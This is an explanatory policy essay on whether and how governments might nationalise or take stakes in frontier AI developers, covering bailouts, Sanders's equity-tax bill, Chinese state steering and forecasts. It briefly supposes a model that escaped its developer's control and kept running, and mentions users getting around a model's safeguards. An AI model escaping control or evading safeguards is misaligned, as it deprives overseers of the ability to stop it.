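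In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that no threshold of ability would lead to sudden effects. They wrote in a guide that September that they don't expect models to stop improving. They also argued that the popularity of chatbots doesn't show fast adoption, because trying a product is much easier than reorganising work around it. Two months later, they published a joint statement with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system far more capable than today's, and that such a system would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when anyone will build one.

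The figures for 2026 support parts of both positions. At third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year, four years after ChatGPT appeared. Few technologies have gained customers so fast. But this revenue equals only about a third of 1 per cent of American national income, and some of it comes from abroad.

Anthropic is a better test, because it has presumably adopted AI more fully than almost any other organisation. Claude now writes most of the company's code, yet METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, automating most of one task speeds up the whole job by much less. Still, doubling the pace of improvement within a year or so is much faster than anything factories achieved with electricity.

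The thesis is weakest on cyberattacks. Slow adoption protects an economy from sudden upheaval, but an attacker doesn't need anyone else to adopt the technology. A small group can start using a model to find software flaws on the day it gets access. Some defenders can be just as quick. Mozilla, an expert software maker with early access, used Anthropic's models to find flaws in Firefox. But a water company with twenty-year-old control systems will take far longer to fix its flaws.

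### The security reasons that remain

If AI stays an ordinary technology, the reasons for nationalisation that depend on one company or country pulling far ahead mostly disappear. No lead would be large enough to decide a war, and no developer would rival the state. A thief who stole a model's weights would gain some months in a competitive market. If a supplier refused certain uses, the Pentagon could switch to another.

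Misuse and failures to contain models during tests would still be problems, but they would resemble the risks of other dangerous industries, which governments handle with licences, inspections and liability.

Dependence on a few suppliers could become more serious as AI becomes more useful and more people rely on it. Losing Fable 5 for 18 days in June was an inconvenience for most users, but it would have been an emergency if hospitals and tax offices had rebuilt their work around it. Chip supply is even more concentrated, because it depends on Nvidia and TSMC.

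Buying a developer would do little about this, because the government would own one supplier that could still fail and would still depend on TSMC. The government could reduce the danger more cheaply by requiring essential services to keep a second supplier, paying a developer to deposit its weights with a third party in case it goes out of business, and keeping an open-weight model ready as a fallback.

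### Taking over developers that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) think the leading AI developers may fail even though many people want their products. They argue that models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and perform much alike, which keeps prices down. Open-source and Chinese competitors are a few months behind and give their models away. If investors conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic will never earn enough, the companies will collapse.

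In that event, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over both companies and divide each in two. Research would go to public institutions like the national laboratories, under congressional oversight. Data centres would become locally or regionally owned utilities with regulated prices. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would be paid like civil servants. Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

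Anthropic is far from meeting their condition, as its shares have risen well above the November offering price, but OpenAI has found it harder to raise money.

In 2008 and 2009, the US government rescued collapsing companies that it considered too important to lose. One was AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed the debts of much of the financial system. Others were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from banks or guarantee them, and which stood behind about half of American mortgages.

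| Company | The state's stake | Terms | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 79.9 per cent in 2008, later 92 per cent | An $85 billion loan at a very high interest rate, which grew into support of up to $182 billion; a new chief executive | Sold its last shares in December 2012, with an official gain of $22.7 billion |
| General Motors | 60.8 per cent of a new company that bought the best assets | About $50 billion; old shareholders lost everything; the government forced out the chief executive | Sold its last shares in December 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion |
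| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Preferred shares, plus the right to buy 79.9 per cent of the ordinary shares for almost nothing | About $190 billion; a federal agency took over the powers of directors and shareholders; from 2012 the Treasury took nearly all profits | Still under government control in late 2025, after paying the Treasury about $300 billion |

In all of these cases, officials feared the damage to others more than the loss of the company. AIG's collapse could have brought down the banks it had insured, and General Motors' collapse would have bankrupted hundreds of parts makers. OpenAI's customers, by contrast, could move to another model within days. The greater danger would come from its debts to cloud companies and the loans behind their data centres. If those threatened the banks, the government could support the lenders without buying OpenAI.

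A useful service can also outlast the company that provides it. WorldCom, which carried much of the internet's traffic, went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud. Its network kept running, and another telephone company eventually bought it.

The legal powers behind the rescues would not help today, so Congress would need to pass a new law for AI. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, lent to AIG under an emergency power that Congress has since narrowed, so it can no longer design a loan for one failing company. The money for General Motors came from a 2008 rescue fund that has closed, and the law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac covers only housing finance.

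When General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009, a new company financed by the Treasury bought its factories and brands within six weeks and left many of its debts behind. The government could bid for a bankrupt AI developer's weights and code in the same way, hire the researchers it wanted and decline the cloud contracts. This would cost far less than buying a healthy company, but the government would have to act quickly because the weights would lose value throughout the case, and it might be bidding against Google or Microsoft. If it only wanted to keep the technology from a hostile state, it could block a foreign buyer under existing law and let an American one buy it.

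Running the companies would be harder than buying them. At third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic cost about $164 billion a year to run, before revenue, while Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research budget at about $200 billion. Limiting training runs would reduce that spending, and customers would still pay fees. But a developer that had failed because customers paid too little would need a subsidy, probably every year.

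Civil service pay would make it hard to keep staff. In March 2009, AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to the division that had ruined it, while the government owned nearly 80 per cent of the company. Managers argued that only the people who had built the division's trades could safely unwind them. The public was furious, but the government still needed the traders. Schneier and Sanders reply that dissatisfied researchers may leave if any private laboratory can still afford them. After a general crash, few laboratories might be able to. If Alphabet survived with its search profits intact, many of the best researchers could move there.

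The rescues also had a different purpose from the essay's proposal. Officials meant to sell the government's stakes in AIG and General Motors, and did so within about five years. Schneier and Sanders want permanent public institutions, for which the atomic laboratories are a closer model. Even arrangements meant to be temporary may not end on time. The government has received $300 billion from its arrangement with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so it has little reason to hurry to end it.

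### Giving the public a share of the profits

A different argument for ownership assumes that AI companies will succeed. In early 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a government stake to the Trump administration. In early June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the largest AI companies, and a few days later President Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He told reporters, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). According to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, he reasoned that Americans would like AI better if they profited from it.

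Senator Bernie Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June. According to the bill summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, it would impose a one-time tax of half the equity in every AI company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, payable in shares. The shares would go to a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list provided by Congress and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, estimated that at June's valuations, paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

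The companies would issue new shares to the Treasury rather than hand over existing ones. *An End to AI Competition?*, published by the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the plan, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 more. Existing shareholders would keep the same number of shares but own half as much of the company. This avoids the trillions of dollars that buying half the industry would cost, provided the courts accept that the levy is a tax. Owners would argue that it is a taking of property, which requires just compensation.

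Companies that combine AI with other businesses would have to separate the two within 90 days. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the AI company could not share directors with the other businesses or lend them money, and they could not own it. Alphabet would have to part with Google DeepMind, which would lose the search profits that pay for its research. The timetable is unrealistic, since AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took about two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

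OpenAI's offer was much smaller. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman had proposed giving the government 5 per cent of OpenAI, a stake then worth about $42.6 billion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and others would give up stakes of the same size, according to the report as relayed in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI was under growing political pressure, so it had reason to want the government as a friendly shareholder. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* cites a Reuters source who said in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

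The model for a small stake is Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion, mostly in grants it had already promised, into 9.9 per cent of the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By late October 2026 the stake was worth about $41 billion, after a peak of $61 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The government made a large profit and gained almost no formal control. The $20 billion fall in a few weeks also shows that such a fund would be an unreliable source of income.

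### What 5 per cent and 50 per cent would bring

The table assumes that the government received shares in OpenAI at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion and paid out 5 per cent of their value each year to about 340 million Americans. The small stake is on Intel's terms and the large one is on those of Sanders's bill.

| | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $62.5 billion | $625 billion |
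| Yearly payout | $3.1 billion, or about $9 a person | $31 billion, or about $92 a person |
| Votes | 5 per cent, normally cast as the board recommends | Half of the votes in every class of shares |
| Directors | None | Representatives whom the commission chooses |

The larger payment depends on applying the tax to the whole industry, including the AI businesses of companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. It also depends on the fund having cash, and because OpenAI makes a loss, the fund would probably have to sell shares to pay people. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, it would own about 30 per cent of OpenAI after ten years, and its share of the votes would fall in proportion.

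With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority of shareholders, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, but it couldn't pass anything alone. That fits Sanders's stated aim of blocking harmful decisions. Shareholders don't vote on which models to release, though, so the commission's representatives on the board would matter more. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* described an early outline of the plan that gave the government as many directors as the other owners.

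Because the tax applies to every class of shares, the fund could also claim half of any special shares that carry the right to choose directors. Buying ordinary shares in Anthropic or OpenAI would not give a government the rights attached to those special shares. A 50 per cent stake under the bill would fall just short of nationalisation, while a 5 per cent stake on Intel's terms would be closer to a small tax.

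### Objections to public shares

In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that officials could favour companies the government owns shares in over their competitors. He compares the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". American Action Forum adds that businesses might choose an AI supplier for its relationship with the White House. The concern is greater when a president negotiates the deals himself. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, and on 1 December Semafor reported that he was weighing a government stake in the company. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

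If the state held equal stakes in every large developer, as Altman and Sanders both propose, it would have much less reason to favour one over another, but it would still have a reason to favour all of them over start-ups and open-weight models. It would also be a single shareholder with influence over every competitor. Sanders's bill forbids the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the commission's representatives have the same goals.

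A government that owns shares in a company loses money when its regulation lowers the company's value. If delaying a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by 5 per cent, a government that owned half the company would lose about $31 billion, compared with $3 billion for one that owned a twentieth. Sanders would address this by giving the shares to a separate commission and requiring its representatives to put goals such as public safety ahead of profit. That would help with the commission's own votes but do less to restrain Congress, which would have promised every voter a payment that rises with the share price.

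Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries that the government would never let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could pay for them with other money. If the companies' value fell, the public would bear half the loss, even though the government would have paid nothing for its shares. Sanders's office claims that the companies would bear the loss, not the government.

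How much a stake deters investment depends on its size. A one-off 5 per cent stake dilutes the owners by less than Anthropic's November share offering did. A 50 per cent stake would deter investors much more, especially because the tax also applies to shares issued later. If a developer sold $10 billion of new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free, so about half of the money would become public property. Investors would back only projects they expected to be worth at least twice their cost. Developers could borrow instead, but their debts are already enormous. A start-up nearing $200 million in sales would have a strong reason to stop growing or move abroad, although the bill has rules against relocating to avoid the tax.

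Norway's state fund, which Sanders cites as a precedent, avoids most of these problems. It holds no more than 10 per cent of any listed company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, and it invests outside Norway, so the Norwegian government rarely regulates the companies it invests in. An American fund that bought non-voting shares of under 10 per cent, on fixed terms for every developer, would share the profits with less danger. An ordinary tax on profits would also share them and would be simpler to run, but it would raise nothing from companies during the years when they grow in value without making a profit.

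### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By early December the government had announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. Trump told TIME in late September that he might take one. In the same interview he rejected nationalising frontier developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Reportedly Wants The Fed To Stop Raising Rates*. In November he said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia, as Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports. In June his treasury secretary wanted to put any shares the government took into savings accounts for children, while his commerce secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

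The Financial Times expected the government to need Congress's approval to take stakes in AI companies, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*. But DeHaven counts 41 other companies in which the administration has acquired stakes without legislation, and expects the new Democratic Congress to investigate those stakes.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passed. The bill also lapses with the old Congress, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that on 2 December he promised to reintroduce a different bill, which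 would ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems.

### A utility or a public alternative

Electricity, the usual comparison for ordinary AI, suggests two arrangements that don't involve the state taking over existing companies. Private companies supply most American homes with power, but regulators control their prices and require them to serve every customer in their area. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that still generates power for most of Tennessee and parts of six neighbouring states.

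Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal proposed both arrangements for AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which Vanderbilt University published in 2024. They oppose relying on a few "national champions", large companies that the government protects, hoping they will beat China. Such companies can become complacent, charge the government what they like and shape policy to suit themselves. Sitaraman and Pascal want the state to build its own computing capacity and models, with its own staff, and to regulate private AI companies much like utilities. Officials would then have an alternative supplier and enough expertise to tell when a contractor was overcharging.

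The case for treating developers as utilities is weaker than the case for a public alternative. Regulators control electricity prices because a second set of power lines would be wasteful, so customers can't change supplier if the first overcharges them. But several companies sell frontier models, and customers can switch quickly. Chips and cloud computing are more concentrated, so a duty to serve all customers on equal terms makes more sense there. Price controls are also known to encourage overbuilding, because regulators usually let a utility earn a fixed return on what it has invested. AI companies already have strong incentives to build data centres, and price controls would add to them.

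For model developers, a duty to serve everyone would also conflict with security. A company that had to accept every customer could not give only trusted organisations access to a model that finds software flaws. Congress could exempt dangerous abilities from the duty, but someone would then have to decide which customers to refuse, which would amount to release control.

A public developer would struggle to keep up with private ones. Switzerland's public universities released a model called Apertus in 2025 and published its weights, training data and methods. It was well behind the best commercial models even then. An American public laboratory would have more money, but it would be competing with companies that spend billions of dollars on research computing every few months.

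The gap between public and private models matters less if AI stays ordinary. A tax office sorting letters or an army scheduling repairs can use a model that is a year or two old, and a public laboratory would give them a supplier that can't withdraw the model or go bankrupt. The laboratory could start with an open-weight model and cost a few billion dollars a year. If models matched top experts, the government would want the best one available, and a public laboratory would be worth little unless it could match the private developers.

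## What could lead a government to decide on a takeover

A government is more likely to take over a developer after an event alarming enough to make the cost and the lawsuits seem minor, and when officials think lighter measures have failed or would take too long. No emergency prompted the ownership proposals of 2026, and none of them has become law.

The Cairo Review expects the lighter measures to come in three stages. The government would first demand reports and tests, then require its consent for some training runs and releases, and finally bring developers into classified work and direct some of their computing capacity.

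A government can take the first steps towards a takeover with little proof. Before the June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5, Amazon's cloud division reportedly warned officials that users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and the government published no evidence, but the restrictions took effect anyway. A president who wanted the government to own Anthropic would need approval from Congress, and would therefore have to make the case in public.

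### An attack traced to a model

If a group used an American model to shut down hospitals in several cities, or to make a virus that killed thousands, the government would almost certainly respond first by controlling the model's release, because it can block a model within a day under export law.

Congress would act next, in a very different mood from today's. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects that after a severe enough "warning shot" many people would want the government to obstruct AI companies as an end in itself. Legislators who know little about AI would dominate the debate, and he thinks their slogan would be "ban superintelligence". If he is right, an attack would be more likely to lead to a ban than to nationalisation, because people who are frightened of a technology usually want it stopped, and a state-owned developer would still be building it.

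The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a useful precedent. Before the attacks, airlines hired private firms to screen passengers. That screening failed, and within ten weeks Congress made it a federal job. The Senate passed its version of the bill by 100 votes to 0. But the airlines stayed in private hands and were offered up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees. The equivalent for AI would be compulsory government testing before release, perhaps with federal inspectors at each developer.

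Investigators would also have to work out which model was responsible, since a takeover would not stop a Chinese open-weight model. If an American model had escaped its developer's control and was still running, officials might seize the data centres for a few days to shut it down, but they would not need the company's shares to do so.

### Stolen weights and a sudden Chinese lead

Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights from American companies, though he offers no proof. He suggests that Congress could order developers to fix their security before they train more powerful models, and he expects both parties to support this. Proof of a theft would probably lead to such a law, with help from the intelligence agencies. Nationalising the companies would be an odd response, since it could not recover the stolen weights.

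A second theft would be more dangerous for the companies, particularly if they had met the government's standards and lost the weights anyway. Officials might then insist on moving the best models to guarded government sites, which would be a large step towards a centralised project.

DeepSeek's release of a new model in January 2025 was a mild test of how Washington reacts to Chinese progress. The Chinese company's model came close to OpenAI's best at the time, apparently at much lower cost, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Trump described the release as a wake-up call for American industry, but the government did not take over any AI companies. But DeepSeek had only narrowed the gap, and a clear Chinese lead would be a much greater shock.

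After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA within a year. Both relied heavily on private contractors. A Chinese lead in AI might similarly prompt the US government to fund a centralised project that companies carry out under contract.

If China got ahead in AI, the case for nationalising American companies would depend largely on how it had done so. Success by a Chinese state programme would give Americans who want a Manhattan Project for AI their best argument yet, but success through competition between private companies would be a poor argument for nationalisation.

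### War, and a refusal in wartime

A war over Taiwan would raise the chance of seizure more than any of these events. TSMC's plants on the island make most of the world's most advanced chips, so fighting or a blockade could cut off the supply. Existing data centres would then be almost irreplaceable, and someone would have to decide who could use them.

The president would probably begin by using the DPA to require companies to supply models and computing capacity to the armed forces first. Developers could keep their owners and some of their customers. But a takeover would also be legally easier than in peacetime. One of the surviving seizure statutes applies when war exists or is imminent, Congress could quickly pass another, and judges tend to defer to the military during a conflict.

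The Cairo Review lists military dependence as a separate trigger for a takeover. Once the armed forces rely on a model to choose targets or defend networks, they will want assured access and the power to override the developer. A developer's refusal would then matter far more than Anthropic's did in February 2026, when the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI.

Refusing would also be legally risky, because it might meet the one condition the government still lacked for seizing a developer under the 1948 law. Most plausibly, the government would then seize that company temporarily, install new managers and promise to return it. However, an outright refusal is unlikely in a real emergency, since even Anthropic objected to only two uses of its models.

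A government is most likely to take outright ownership of an AI company after a financial collapse, the case Schneier and Sanders have in mind, because a failing company is cheap and its owners may welcome a buyer.

### How Beijing controls its developers

China's government has small stakes in some of its AI companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the popular chatbot Doubao, and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. In 2025 investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities bought stakes in Zhipu, which develops the GLM models. The 1 per cent stake is valuable mainly for the board seat, which lets an official learn of decisions early and object to them.

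The Communist Party also has access to companies through party branches inside them. Chinese law requires companies to allow party activities on their premises, and the party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three members work. A branch can pass on the authorities' wishes to managers, though outsiders seldom learn how much difference this makes.

Regulation probably matters more than either. Since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register most models before offering them to the Chinese public. Officials also influence which chips companies buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

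In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows that travel limits apply across the industry.

China therefore controls some of its developers' important decisions without owning the companies. Its rules give it permanent power over public releases at home, whereas the American controls of 2026 were improvised. But Chinese companies seem largely free to choose their own research and products. The government also lets them publish the weights of some of their best models, which it probably wouldn't do if it regarded those models as weapons.

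The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has less need to seize a developer because it has many other ways to direct one. A takeover could also drive away engineers and slow the work. Chinese policy documents emphasise pay, attracting talent and letting researchers move between companies and institutes, which suggests that officials are aware of this risk.

The military role of Chinese AI developers is disputed. In June 2026, the Cairo Review found no evidence that they were deeply involved in China's military industry. A year earlier, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces and intelligence services, but published nothing to support the claim.

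Beijing might take harder measures if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, if a model helped to cause serious unrest, or if there were a threat of war over Taiwan. Even then, The Cairo Review expects Beijing to start with tighter licences, a stronger party presence and direct instructions, and to take formal ownership of a company only if it remained unmanageable.

### How a takeover in one country would press the other

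An American takeover would put more pressure on China than a Chinese one would put on the United States. Many American analysts already consider China's developers effectively nationalised, so a formal takeover there would change their views little. It would still help American politicians who wanted to do the same.

If the US government took over a developer, the Chinese government would probably conclude that the United States had built something decisive. The Cairo Review lists several conditions under which it expects China to act, including evidence that American developers have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities. Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and reports of Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, as signs of militarisation.

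According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan to slow frontier AI development as an attempt to curb China's AI development. If Beijing distrusts even a company that asks for restraint, an American assurance that a takeover was purely about safety would do little to persuade it. The channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September could help a little, since officials could at least explain a takeover before the other side guessed at the reason.

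States also buy into AI companies for reasons other than rivalry. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that India's government might take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which has used publicly funded computing. He counts such stakes, along with subsidies and export controls, as the beginning of nationalisation. By that definition, almost every government with an AI policy has begun to nationalise, so the Indian case is better evidence that governments take small stakes for ordinary economic reasons, without a crisis or any wish to run the company.

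### The president and the new Congress

Trump wants shares in AI companies, opposes nationalising them and has refused to slow them down. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September. His stated opposition to a takeover is weak evidence of what he would do in an emergency, because he changes course quickly. On the morning of 5 June 2026 David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". Hours later Trump said that the government might take stakes in three developers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

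When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*). In the House, they will have at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 (The Korea Times 2026, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*). Three House races were still open on 2 December, with a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

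The Democrats' new majorities are enough to investigate AI companies but not to pass laws alone. They would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. Wiblin thinks they could find four for an AI bill, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley also want rules. But AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Trump has promised to veto the new majority's legislation. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, which leaves the Democrats 11 short in the Senate and at least 28 short in the House.

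Congress could attach smaller measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests doing this to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models. A takeover would be much too large to pass this way.

A nationalisation law would also require Democrats to trust Trump with control of the company. They plan to investigate his administration and have not ruled out impeaching him, so few would want to put the most capable AI systems under his command. Even members who like public ownership might prefer to wait for another president. A catastrophe could overcome these doubts, but without one, a law to nationalise a developer is very unlikely before his term ends in January 2029. Trump could try a temporary seizure on his own, but he would then have to defend it in court.

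According to The Cairo Review, a draft bill by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. This is contingency planning, far from a programme to buy the companies.

### What the public wants

Americans are wary of AI, but this is only weak evidence of their views on who should own it. Wiblin reports that four in five, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if this slows development. His figures match a 2025 Gallup survey, which asked people to choose between maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

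The question measures support for regulation, and someone who wants stricter rules for airlines may still oppose a state-owned airline. Wiblin also reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, but this doesn't show who they think should own it either. In a useful poll on nationalisation, respondents would have to be told the alternatives and the price.

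Some commentators want public ownership on security grounds. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Ackerman and Sanders argue from the left, while the officials who pressed Anthropic hardest in 2026 were Republicans. A crisis could briefly unite the two groups, though they would disagree about what the state should do with the companies afterwards.

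### What the companies are asking for

Sam Altman has been unusually open to nationalisation. In March 2026, shortly after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, he said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI "were a government project", but that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism.

Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, thinks the AI industry is bringing the threat of nationalisation on itself. He warned in March that companies could not announce the end of white-collar jobs, refuse to help the military and expect to stay private. In June he said he had been telling technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". He also criticised companies that blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Karp sells software to the armed forces, so he benefits when other companies cooperate with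 them. But he is right that developers weaken their case against state control when they compare their products to nuclear weapons.

Most leading developers now ask for regulation, but they disagree on whether the government should be able to block a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Anthropic went further that month, proposing a government agency, similar to an aviation regulator, that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

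In November, Amodei (2026) went further still in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause, because he argues that powerful AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. But he wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators inside companies, and that limit how fast AI may improve itself. Under his proposal, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, a regulator could halt training or deployment above certain thresholds if safeguards were missing, even without an immediate danger. A developer with a much more capable model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to build the next one. Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this wait, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

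Amodei, who heads one of the most valuable AI companies, is asking for what amounts to soft nationalisation. If Congress adopted his plan, the state would have a lasting veto over some of a developer's most important decisions.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction but wants rival developers to continue. In a statement around the same time, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed common limits on superintelligence and said companies should prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing the next threshold. They also defended competition as a check on concentrated power, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark in March about a government project.

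Sacks calls Anthropic's plan regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to burden its competitors. He says a template bill circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists would apply to models using as little as a hundredth of the computation that today's frontier models need, and so could cover start-ups that only adapt an open-weight model. Amodei says the rules should fall only or mainly on frontier developers. The threshold in the final text would show whether the rules reach such start-ups.

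Whatever Anthropic's motives, its plan would probably make a takeover less likely, because a president facing an emergency could order a halt under an ordinary law and would have less reason to improvise. Inspectors inside a company would make it easier for the government to run it later, but the main obstacles to a takeover have always been law and money, not ignorance of how developers work.

### Forecasts of nationalisation

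No sound forecast of nationalisation exists. The most carefully defined one is Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a market on a site where people bet with play money. It covers events before 1 January 2030. "Hard nationalisation" means that the US government acquires majority ownership and voting rights. Comprehensive control also counts, for example if most of these conditions hold:

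- all staff become federal employees with security clearances
- the government appoints or approves executives
- all of the company's research is classified and belongs to the government
- the government is the only legal distributor of its products

The definition of "soft nationalisation" is much easier to meet. It requires government control in two of three areas (management, operations and finance), and a single measure is enough to count as control in an area. Unusually strict federal cybersecurity rules would count as control of operations, and compulsory profit-sharing would count as control of finance. A company subject to both could therefore qualify even if it made every important decision itself.

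*Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, covers the same two categories. Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* covers only whether the US government will own at least 5 per cent of one of those companies or xAI by 2026. An arrangement like the one with Intel would count.

| Question | Odds | Date of the odds | Participants |
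|---|---|---|---|
| Hard nationalisation of any frontier developer by 2030 (Manifold) | 47 per cent | September 2025 | Apparently 9 |
| Soft nationalisation of any frontier developer by 2030 (Manifold) | 78 per cent | September 2025 | Apparently 9 |
| Hard nationalisation of any frontier developer by 2030 (Metaculus) | 40 per cent | November 2025 | 2 |
| Soft nationalisation of any frontier developer by 2030 (Metaculus) | 75 per cent | November 2025 | 2 |
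| Government stake of at least 5 per cent by 2026 (Manifold) | 10 per cent | December 2025 | Apparently 7 |

Two or even nine forecasters are too few for a reliable crowd estimate. The odds are also hard to reconcile. The Metaculus forecasters gave no single company or group in the list more than a 16 per cent chance of hard nationalisation, yet they gave a 40 per cent chance that at least one would be taken over this way. Those figures would be roughly consistent if the takeovers were unrelated, but a single crisis would probably affect several developers at once.

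Older markets have similar problems. A January 2025 copy of Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* lists related questions with a 42 per cent chance that a top American developer would be nationalised by 2030, and a 44 per cent chance that the United States or Britain would nationalise any frontier developer by 2035. The second question covers five more years and another country, so its probability should be much more than two points higher. All of these odds also predate the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the June export order and the November elections.

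## What a government takeover would change

If the government took over a single developer, its competitors would carry on as before. The effects people most hope for or fear would come from a centralised project that absorbed every developer. Such a project is most fairly compared with several regulated private developers, since no government is likely to leave expert-level models unregulated.

### Racing between developers

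The main safety argument for merging developers is that competition tempts each of them to skip precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple mathematical model of a race to work out when this happens.

In their race, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Three more numbers describe the race:

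- **n** is the number of teams.
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
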